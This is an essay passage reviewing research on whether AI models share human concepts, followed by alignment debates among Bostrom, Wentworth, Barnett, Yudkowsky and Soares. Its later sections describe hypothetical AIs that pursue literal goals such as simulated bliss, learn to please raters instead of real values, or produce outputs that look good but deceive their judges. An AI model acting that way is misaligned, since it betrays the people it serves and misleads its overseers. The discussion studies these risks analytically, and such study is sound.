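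Even a perfect score on a test of similarity judgments would not show where a model draws the boundary of a concept. A model could place happiness close to joy and far from grief, exactly as people do, and still count someone with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres as happy. Researchers would discover this only if the test included such a case.

### How much people differ from one another

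No model can match everyone's concepts if those concepts differ from person to person. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues measured how much Americans' concepts of ten common animals and ten well-known politicians differ. They gave each of 1,799 people one target, such as a finch, and asked which of two others, such as a whale or a penguin, was more similar to it. Each person answered 36 of these questions twice.

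People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they weren't answering at random. The researchers then used a statistical model to group people with similar answers, allowing for inconsistent ones. They found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The chance that two random people belonged to the same group ranged from about 14% to 70% for animals and from 13% to 33% for politicians.

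Marti and colleagues also report that agreement between people averaged 50% and was as low as 33% for some targets, which they take to mean that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree. But on a question with only two possible answers, two random people will agree about half the time when opinion is evenly split, and more often otherwise. The 33% therefore can't be a plain rate of agreement, so the group results are a safer guide.

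In a second experiment, 1,000 other people answered yes-or-no questions about the same animals and politicians. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. As the researchers acknowledge, the disagreement may show only that people mean different things by "graceful".

The paper treats each group as having a different concept, which is a strong interpretation. Two people who disagree about whether a whale or a penguin is more like a finch will still agree that neither animal is a finch. They organise what they know about finches differently, but they may sort almost every real bird the same way.

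People also didn't realise how much they differed. For most questions, they expected about two-thirds of the others to agree with them, whatever the true figure was. Developers who write their own test cases for happiness or consent could easily make the same mistake and treat one group's concept as everyone's.

Disagreement among people also limits the score a model can get. THINGS, the largest odd-one-out dataset, contains 4.7 million choices that 12,340 people made among photographs of 1,854 objects. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimate that the highest achievable score on this dataset is about 68%, based on how consistently different people answered. A model that matches 60% of the choices is therefore only about 8 percentage points below the maximum.

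### Agreement between models

If very different models learned the same concepts, that would be some evidence that those concepts come from the world rather than from any one system's design. According to EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), MIT researchers proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024 after finding that more capable models had more similar representations, even when one model had learned from text and the other from images.

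Two years later, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), from the Swiss university EPFL, identified two other reasons the scores could have risen.

One factor that can inflate similarity scores is the width of the networks, meaning how many numbers they use to represent each item. Many of these scores, including the centred kernel alignment (CKA) that Usama and Chang used, are above zero even for two unrelated networks. The part of a CKA score due to chance grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the width and n is the number of items. This ratio ranged from 0.19 to 8 in the comparisons that the team repeated, so chance raised the scores of wider models much more than those of narrower ones.

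Depth can also raise the reported similarity between two networks. Nobody knows in advance which layers correspond, so researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 chances of a high score, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that each picture was paired with the wrong text. They then repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they knew the score τ that unrelated data would exceed only 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

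(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the observed score is below τ. Suppose two small models score 0.30 and τ is 0.10, while two large models score 0.50 and τ is 0.40. The calibrated scores are 0.22 and 0.17, so the large models are less alike than the small ones, although their raw score was much higher.

The team applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a language model and an image model, using 1,024 pictures with matching texts. Before calibration, the correlation between CKA scores and the language model's ability was 0.86. After calibration, it fell to 0.45, and the team found no systematic increase in scores with model size. Nearest-neighbour overlap hardly changed, and its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. More capable language models therefore matched image models more closely on which items are close together, but not on how far apart items are. The result was similar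 for video, although only the larger video models showed the trend.

The team named its revised version the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student. The hypothesis is that networks converge on which items are close neighbours, but not necessarily on how all the items are arranged overall. This is a weaker claim than the Platonic hypothesis, which implies it.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that the EPFL team's two measures differ in two ways at once. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA covers the whole map and depends on distances. To separate these differences, they used a score that covers the whole map but ignores distances. It takes the shortest set of links that joins all the items in each system, then calculates the proportion of links the two systems share.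 In the animal example, people's links are dog–wolf and dog–cat, and the model's are dog–wolf and wolf–cat. They share one of two links, so the score is 0.5.

This score also rose with ability after calibration. When You and colleagues required the lengths of the shared links to match more and more closely, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened, locally and across the whole map. They conclude that models converge on which items are related, at every scale, but much less on the distances between them.

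Their global score depends heavily on local links, though. The shortest set always includes the link between each item and its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the set. Two systems that agreed only about nearest neighbours would therefore score well.

Both teams agree that distances match poorly. This matters because we can't work out where either of two models would set a concept's boundary just from knowing that they agree about its neighbours. For example, both might put a white lie next to an ordinary lie, but if one puts them very close together and the other leaves a wide gap, the first may count the white lie as dishonest and the second may not.

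The language models in the EPFL study are also several generations old. The calibration doesn't involve people, so two models could have all the same neighbours even if people shared few of them.

### Agreement between models and people

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024), later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Du, Fu and colleagues gave models the odd-one-out task at the same scale as people. They collected 4.7 million choices about the 1,854 THINGS objects from language models and multimodal models, which also process images. They used these choices to position each object along 66 dimensions, so that objects the models treated as similar were close together.

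The objects fell into groups much like those in human judgments, and the researchers could interpret what the dimensions stood for. The positions also corresponded to activity in brain regions that respond to bodies, places and faces. Du and colleagues conclude that the models' concepts share fundamental similarities with human ones, though they are not identical.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues used the reverse dictionary task, in which a model reads a description, such as a round, glowing object in the night sky, and gives the word for it, in this case "moon". LLaMA3-70B, a language model from Meta, gave the exact word 80% of the time after one example and 89% after 24. The researchers then treated the internal activity that each description produced in the model as the model's concept.

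These concepts predicted 52.4% of people's odd-one-out choices. Guessing would score 33.3% and the best possible score is 67.7%, so this is a little over halfway between the two. FastText, an older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words around it, predicted 43.5%, about 30% of the way. The comparison is somewhat unfair to both systems because people had seen photographs and the systems had not. The model did worst when people's choices depended on colour or texture.

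The model did better on more specific questions. The researchers took 52 pairs of a category and a feature, such as animals and speed, and compared the model's ordering of the items with people's average ratings. The median correlation was 0.82, and 48 of the 52 correlations were above 0.5. The weakest was for how old different kinds of clothing are. The model therefore had a good deal of knowledge that a single overall similarity score doesn't show.

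The researchers also used the model's concepts to predict the brain activity of three people looking at pictures of the objects. For each small region of the brain, they fitted a linear formula that predicted its response from the model's numbers. This worked across much of the visual system, especially in areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. In areas that process the early stages of vision, a map built from people's similarity judgments explained more of the brain activity.

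A fitted formula can discard most of the model's numbers and rescale the rest, so a good fit shows that the model contains the information, not that the brain organises it in the same way. The researchers add that a language model doesn't necessarily use these concepts when it writes ordinary text. That would be one way for a model to represent concepts well but still have potemkin understanding.

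### Where the match is weak

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested a wider range of words, including abstract ones like "justice". They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini to rate about 4,400 words on 18 scales, and compared the answers with ratings from thousands of people. Seven scales, including how pleasant or exciting a word is, weren't about particular senses or movements. Six asked how much people experience what the word refers to through each sense, and five asked about actions with different parts of the body.

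For each model and scale, the researchers compared how well the model agreed with individual people and how well those people agreed with one another. On the general scales, they found no sign that the model agreed less in 16 of 28 comparisons. The same was true in only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for actions, all of them with GPT-4. GPT-4 also did as well as a person on all seven general scales.

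Matching people's ratings as well as another person does is an easier standard than it seems, because ratings vary a lot from person to person. Someone who gave the average rating for every item would agree with most people better than they agree with one another, so a model that has learned those averages can meet the standard without resembling any actual person.

The models did well on how good or bad a word feels, which is partly encouraging for a concept like happiness. But judging whether a particular person is happy requires far more than knowing that "happiness" is a pleasant word. If the embodied view is right and the concept depends on bodily feelings, the models' weak results on the senses and actions may matter too.

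Training on images might close some of the gap. GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, and they improved most over GPT-3.5 and PaLM on the scales most closely related to vision. The strength of a scale's relation to vision explained about 70% of the variation in improvement for the OpenAI models and 26% for Google's. But the newer models probably differed from the older ones in other ways, so images may not account for all of the improvement. Xinhua (2025) reports that multimodal models also matched people's choices better in the study by Du and colleagues.

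The largest comparison, *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), tested 77 open-weight models on 128 everyday objects. Models that had learned from images matched human concepts no better than the others in a direct comparison, and did worse once the researchers accounted for other differences between the models. Few of the models had learned from images, so whether it helps remains an open question.

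### Do larger models match people better?

Studdiford and colleagues tested models with 100 million to 42 billion adjustable weights. They asked each model 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third, and built a map of the objects from its answers. They then rotated, shifted and scaled the map to fit a human one as closely as possible, and measured how much of the human map it explained.

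Larger models matched people better, with a correlation of 0.45 between size and fit. But when the researchers put all the models' features into one analysis, size explained nothing beyond what the other features did. Size may still matter, because two of the features that remained important were measures of the network's width, and larger models are usually wider.

The strongest predictor was instruction tuning, in which developers train a model to follow requests. This may bring a model's concepts closer to ours, or it may just make the model better at the test, since a model that doesn't follow the instruction to name one of two objects will produce a poor map regardless of its concepts.

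The researchers repeated the analysis with 213 words for emotions, which are closer to the concepts at issue in "make us happy". Instruction-tuned models and wider models again matched people better. Among the objects, models matched people better on furniture and containers than on animals and food, and better on typical examples than on words with several meanings.

Two further results are evidence against the idea that capability alone brings a closer match. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored about 91% on a demanding test of reasoning, but several open models with much lower scores had maps of everyday objects that were closer to people's. FastText also did notably well, although it is far smaller than any of the language models and can't reason. These tests don't cover the most recent models, and they measure only one kind of similarity.

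### Copying or discovery

The main difficulty in interpreting all of these comparisons is that a language model may place a lion near a tiger and far from a banjo only because it reproduces how people write about them. FastText's success suggests that learning which words occur together is enough to produce this arrangement.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues describe their results as human-like concepts emerging from language prediction, without contact with the real world. The model had no such contact, but the people who wrote its training text did, and they had already sorted the world into concepts. Image models have a similar advantage, because even those trained without captions learn from photographs that people chose to take, usually of things people have words for.

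Whether language models copied their concepts from people doesn't matter much if the question is whether they understand us. Children also learn most of their concepts from other people, and we don't consider a child's concept of a promise worse for that reason. But copying matters a great deal for the stronger claim that any capable mind would arrive at our concepts, even one that had learned only from telescope data.

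Both explanations can be true at once. People may write about dogs and wolves in similar ways because the animals really are alike, so a model that copies the text would learn a natural abstraction indirectly.

The findings so far don't clearly show whether models copy human concepts or discover them for themselves. Models match people worst on colour, texture and bodily action. Copying could explain this, because people may rarely describe these things in detail. But a model that discovered concepts for itself would have the same gaps, because it has never touched or moved anything. The agreement between image models and language models is harder to explain as copying from text, at least when the image models were trained without text, but it could still come from people's choice of photographs.

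A better test would use data that people had not selected. Researchers could train a network on recordings from cameras on ocean buoys or wild animals, then look for human concepts in it. AlphaZero is the closest existing case, since it formed many human chess concepts without seeing human games, but people designed the game.

Another test would use human writing that conflicts with other evidence. For centuries, many writers classed whales as fish. Researchers could train a model on their books together with unlabelled measurements of animals' bones, blood and DNA. If the model placed whales closer to cows than to cod, despite everything it had read, it would have discovered a better grouping rather than copied the human one. Researchers could repeat the test with larger models to see whether capability makes discovery more likely.

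Researchers could test whether models copy their concepts from people by training separate models on different languages and comparing each model with speakers of every language. If models copy, each should match speakers of its own language best, and the gap should be widest for concepts on which the cultures differ. If the concepts came from the world instead, every model should match every group about equally well.

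Consent would be much harder to test because no instrument measures it. The closest test might be to train a model with no exposure to language on a very large collection of silent videos of people trading, courting, performing surgery and fighting. If the model grouped a patient who had been lied to with a customer who had been threatened, and separated both from people who had agreed freely, that would be strong evidence that the concept doesn't have to come from humans. If it failed, we would not know whether the concept is peculiar to humans or whether silent video leaves out too much of what people know and intend.

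## Whether human values are a special case

Human values could be an exception to whatever holds for other concepts. A system might understand "chair" and "promise" as well as anyone and still not understand "good". For example, a network might learn to tell a willing patient from a deceived one without learning that deceiving patients is wrong.

If people disagree about whether a tree stump with a cushion on it is a chair, once they know its shape and what people do with it, they have nothing left to find out and can settle the matter by agreeing how to use the word. Promises depend on customs as well as physical facts, but someone who knows the customs, the words and the situation can usually tell whether anybody made one. An argument about goodness, however, can continue after everyone has agreed on the facts. Two people may agree about how a farm's hens live, what the hens feel and what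 the eggs cost, and still disagree about whether it is wrong to run the farm, without either of them misunderstanding the word "wrong".

In the early 1990s the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons adapted Putnam's story about the planet with a different kind of water. People on their planet use "good" as we do, to praise and recommend things, but follow different standards. For example, we might call an action good if it has the best results, while they call it good if it keeps to certain rules. Horgan and Timmons thought we would say these people disagree with us about what is good, though we wouldn't say Putnam's people disagree with us about water. If that is right, a machine could have the concept of goodness and apply it to quite different things, whereas a machine that sorted chairs very differently from people would lack the concept of a chair. A machine could therefore lack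 our moral standards without misunderstanding anything, and the standards are what matter if it acts on our behalf.

### Current values and considered values

The phrase "human values" has two meanings, and people in this debate often switch between them. Someone's current values are what they say they care about and what they choose now. Their considered values are what they would endorse if they knew the relevant facts and had fully thought through the arguments. Yudkowsky calls a version of considered values that covers everyone "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be.

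Even at a given moment, the values people state can differ from the ones they act on. A man may say that honesty matters to him more than anything and flatter his boss every day. A survey would record his claim about honesty, while a model trained on his emails might predict the flattery.

Nearly all the evidence about AI models concerns current values. Models can predict how people rate words and actions, and researchers have found internal directions in them for fairness and similar concepts. But these results don't show that a model could work out anyone's considered values. In 1700, a perfect predictor of what European merchants said about the slave trade would have predicted that most of them didn't object to it. Their descendants concluded, after a long argument, that it was a terrible wrong. The predictor's accuracy about the merchants would not have shown whether it could foresee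 that conclusion.

A reader of Barnett's essay argued that anyone can find out current values by asking GPT-4, or a random person, whereas working out considered values would be about as hard as making new discoveries in science. The reader was writing in 2023, and a more capable model might be able to do it. But scientists can check a theory with an experiment, and nobody has a list of the correct answers about considered values. The reader also doubted that considered values are well defined. People might reach different conclusions depending on which arguments they heard first, and then there would be no single answer for a machine to find.

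### Wentworth's estimates

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth makes an unusually explicit case that AI might learn human values during ordinary training. He starts with a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. It would predict everything they did, so it would contain their values in the same sense that their bodies do. But nobody would know where in the simulation to find those values, so nobody could use them as a goal. The same is true of trees in a simulated forest. Yet real neural networks, which have far less capacity, often represent trees simply, with one neuron or one direction in their activity. He thinks this is because "tree" is a natural abstraction.

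He expects something similar for values, though he admits that a tree is an object, while values are a property of an object, a human, roughly as branching patterns are a property of trees. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict, including neural networks, would end up with a simple representation of human values.

The AI would still have to act on that representation. Developers can train it on data about what people want, but the data are only a proxy. If people rate the AI's answers, for instance, training rewards whatever answers the raters approve of, including those they approve of by mistake. Wentworth suggests that noisy data could help, because the AI might score well by using its existing representation of human values and never learn to score better by modelling the raters. The data would have to be good enough to point towards human values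 but too poor for the AI to learn how they were collected, and he concedes that there may be no such data.

He put the chance of success at this stage at 10–20%, assuming that the system had the simple representation. Multiplying by the 70% chance that it would have that representation gives 7–14%. His overall estimate was about 10%, and perhaps half that in the long term, as AIs help to build their successors. Most of his pessimism in *Alignment By Default* was therefore about what an AI would act on, since he thought it would probably represent human values.

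In a 2021 comment, he said the 70% had been his estimate that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and that the things people care about are natural abstractions. He said he would now put it at 85% or more. He was less certain whether values themselves are natural abstractions, and he gave no figure for that. The claim about the things people care about is narrower than what he wrote in 2020, when he attached the 70% to a simple representation of human values. It is also easier to believe, because two people can both have the concepts of a tree, a friend and a prison, and care about all three, but disagree about which matters most.

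According to Wentworth, the main kind of argument against values being natural abstractions is that they differ so much between distant cultures. This is a problem under his own test for a natural latent, which requires that you could learn it from either of two parts of the world. Suppose the two parts are a Jain monk who tries not to harm insects and a soldier in Genghis Khan's army. From either one, you could learn that humans avoid pain, want company and care about their children, but you could not learn from the monk what the soldier thought about massacring a city. Only values that nearly everyone shares pass the test, and these would rarely be enough to decide a hard case.

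### Many moralities fit the same facts

Differences between cultures would matter less if a clever enough learner could work out who was right, as it often can when the dispute is about facts. In the discussion of Barnett's essay, a defender of MIRI's position said that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, but not when it has the wrong preferences. An AI with a poor theory of human psychology will make bad predictions, and the faulty reasoning behind them will probably cause errors in other subjects too. But an AI can predict eclipses equally well whether or not it cares about human welfare.

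The same applies to moral standards. Suppose one group forbids all lies, another allows harmless ones, and a third allows any lie to an outsider. An AI could learn exactly how each group would judge every case, but it could not learn from any further observation which group's standard to use when someone asks whether a particular lie is wrong. It could also invent standards that nobody has ever held but that are just as consistent with everything it had observed.

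Another participant answered that training can also correct a model's moral errors, since developers can reward good moral judgments as easily as true statements. If a model learns never to lie, for example, they can penalise it when it refuses to lie to protect someone from the Nazis. This is a fair reply, and it helps to explain why language models usually give moral answers that their users find reasonable. But people provide this correction, so it covers only the cases they think of and can judge. Goodness therefore looks more like a convergent abstraction, which depends on human data, than one that any learner would get from the world.

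Human values may have a small common core. Nearly every society praises people who return favours and help their families, probably because people who depend on one another need such rules. Aliens who lived in groups might well have them too. A single machine with no equals might not need them, though it could still learn about them to predict us.

Some philosophers believe that any sufficiently rational mind could discover moral truths, much as it could discover mathematics. If they are right, a superintelligence might understand goodness better than we do. But if its judgments differed from ours, we would have trouble telling whether we were mistaken or the machine had the wrong concept of goodness.

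### Does the concept arrive in time?

Bostrom considers an AI given the goal "make us happy". One plan, more efficient than using electrodes, is to copy people's minds into a computer, give the copies the digital equivalent of a drug, and replay one recorded minute of their bliss forever. He imagines a reader objecting that a superintelligence must know that nobody wanted this. Bostrom answers that the AI "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant", but that its final goal is to make us happy, not to do what its programmers meant.

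He was describing a finished superintelligence. Its programmers had to write the goal before any machine knew what happiness was.

Barnett argued in 2023 that GPT-4 had made one part of this problem, value specification, look easier. Value specification means obtaining a function that people can consult to find out how good an outcome is. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares had presented this as hard in itself, apart from the difficulty of making an AI care about the answer. In a 2017 talk, for example, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this a fairly realistic picture of AI and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about.

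GPT-4 could identify the flood in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" as an outcome Mickey didn't want when he enchanted a broom to fetch water. Barnett believed that its successors would soon be able to judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, and that developers could then use those judgments to train other systems.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, expected superintelligences to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the hard part, as with the Outcome Pump, was getting all the detail of human wishes into an AI's preferences.

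Soares's reply came closer to addressing Barnett's actual claim. He said the difficulty had always been in finding concepts that are "robustly worth optimizing for", not in knowing that you should call for help if Alice is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. He didn't think ordinary people could find such concepts directly either. He thought sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, by telling the AI to pursue whatever they would conclude after reflection. But if a model like GPT-4 had to work out what people would conclude, small flaws in its account of how they reflect could lead to very different results.

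Soares also predicted that if developers trained one of the next models only on data from before 1990 and asked it what superintelligent machines should do, it wouldn't propose coherent extrapolated volition or anything similar. He called this only a loose test of the relevant ability, since suggesting that an AI should follow people's reflection is much easier than doing the reflection. The models he was referring to are now well out of date.

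A colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares said that they had used the cauldron story to illustrate how hard it is to formally describe a machine that fills a cauldron without serious side effects, and that it had never been about whether an AI could follow instructions. That may be what they intended, but Barnett's reading is understandable given what Soares said about Mickey's objective.

Barnett protested that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger had all misread him as saying that MIRI expected AI not to understand human values. He had explicitly denied saying this in his essay, and he added a note complaining that their replies had been popular anyway. He was right that he hadn't said it, but Soares's point about optimisation is a serious objection to the claim he did make.

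One critic pointed out that a short program could dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answered what was good, and nobody would say this had solved much of the problem. Others replied that the person on the telephone would know little about the decision, would think more slowly than the AI and couldn't answer millions of calls. A language model built into the AI would have none of these limitations, so it would be more useful than the telephone, but its moral judgment might be no better than that person's.

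### The quarrel over one sentence

A similar argument began in 2025, after a writer known as JDP published an essay about the different outcomes people call doom. He wrote that, contrary to Bostrom, before AIs are superintelligent they will probably understand what we mean by the goals we give them. As evidence of Bostrom's view, he cited the sentence saying that the AI may understand what we meant. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that Bostrom says the opposite of what JDP attributed to him.

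JDP said he meant the moment when programmers set the goal. If they describe happiness badly and training builds that description into the AI, in his view the whole process has misunderstood them, whatever the finished machine knows. On his reading, things go wrong in Bostrom's story because no good representation of happiness exists at that moment. Neural networks can now have one long before superintelligence, so developers could use it when they set the goal.

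Another participant found this use of "misunderstand" very odd, and compared it to saying that a computer misunderstands a programmer who makes a syntax error. A more substantial objection was that developers can't necessarily use a representation just because it exists. Human brains already represented happiness well in 2014, but programmers couldn't copy that representation into a machine. According to this critic, developers still can't extract a concept from one AI and reliably make it the goal of another. Bostrom could therefore have expected weaker AIs to understand happiness without changing his conclusion.

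JDP agreed that the representation wouldn't be enough by itself. He expects bad results if developers simply train an AI to please a language model that acts as judge. He claims that a problem nobody knew how to solve even in principle has become "merely tricky".

Much of this disagreement comes from people using the same words differently. Habryka used "understand" for what the finished AI knows, while JDP used it for whether the process of building the AI captured what people meant. After JDP explained his reasoning at length, Habryka said he could at least see the shape of the argument. In the earlier dispute, Barnett used "specifying" human values to mean producing a function that people can consult, while Yudkowsky was concerned with getting those values into an AI's goals.

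They also disagreed about which values the function had to capture. Barnett meant current values, as judged by a roughly ordinary person. Yudkowsky often meant something closer to considered values. In *Magical Categories*, for example, he wrote that people haven't imagined most of the borderline cases the future could contain, and would need real moral arguments to settle them. Barnett replied that Yudkowsky sometimes asks for much less. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that he isn't talking about perfect alignment, and that current techniques can't deliver even an AI that doesn't kill literally everyone. An ordinary person's judgment is good enough to rule out killing everyone.

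Two disagreements remain. One is whether developers can use a good representation of our values to determine what an AI pursues. The other is whether a representation about as good as an ordinary person's judgment would be good enough for a very powerful planner. The evidence favours Barnett and JDP on timing, because usable representations of people's current values exist well before superintelligence. Developers therefore no longer have to define happiness from scratch, as Bostrom's programmers did. We can conclude much less from this about considered values.

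### When a powerful system optimises for the concept

Suppose a model's concept of happiness agrees with ours on all but one in a million plans, and the exceptions are terrible plans that the model rates above every good one. Testers who check 1,000 random plans have a 99.9% chance of finding nothing wrong. A planner that searches a billion plans for the highest rating will find about 1,000 of the terrible ones and choose one of them. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a concept could pass every ordinary test and still fail when a powerful system optimises for it.

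Bostrom describes how an AI whose goal is to maximise pleasure could create simulated minds and leave out everything its definition of pleasure doesn't require, such as memory, language and the senses. The result might score extremely well by that definition without containing anyone we would call happy.

Barnett agrees that this is a danger, so he and Soares are closer on this point than they seem in their debate. He wrote that a human-level specification of our values might produce strange failures when a system optimised it to the extreme, and he hoped that millions of AIs with roughly human abilities and good values would help prevent them.

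One promising precaution is for an AI to estimate how uncertain its ratings are and avoid plans it has little reason to trust. Developers could also require two separately trained models to approve each plan. If the models' errors were independent, both would be wrong about one plan in a trillion, and a search of a billion plans would have about a 0.1% chance of finding such a plan. But the errors probably wouldn't be independent, because models learn from similar data. An altered image that fools one classifier often fools others.

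Searching less would also help. A system that considered 1,000 plans and took the best would have only a 0.1% chance of coming across a terrible one. Today's chatbots mostly answer requests and don't search for the best possible state of the world, which may be one reason their imperfect concepts cause fewer disasters than Bostrom's examples suggest. The same concepts could be more dangerous in a robot, which can act in more ways and so has more chances to reach cases where its concepts differ from ours.

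This problem also arises with concepts other than values. A planner trying to grow as many trees as possible might cover the land with seedlings that barely count as trees, but anyone could see that the land wasn't a forest. It is harder to check whether an outcome is good, because the planner may find outcomes that mislead the people judging them. Soares recalled an example of Yudkowsky's in which an AI considers whether its objective is what people value or what they give a thumbs-up. The AI could find out by producing something that looked good but wasn't, and seeing whether people rated it highly.

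Even a perfect copy of the human concept of goodness might not be safe. Barnett asked whether MIRI's supporters thought a very moral and intelligent person would destroy the world if they became godlike. One answered that a person below some level of morality and intelligence probably would, but didn't know where that level was. A good neighbour won't necessarily make a good judge or general, and people have done little serious thinking about how to use godlike power well. Nobody has applied our concept of goodness with that much power, so a machine that shared it exactly could also share mistakes we have never had the chance to discover.
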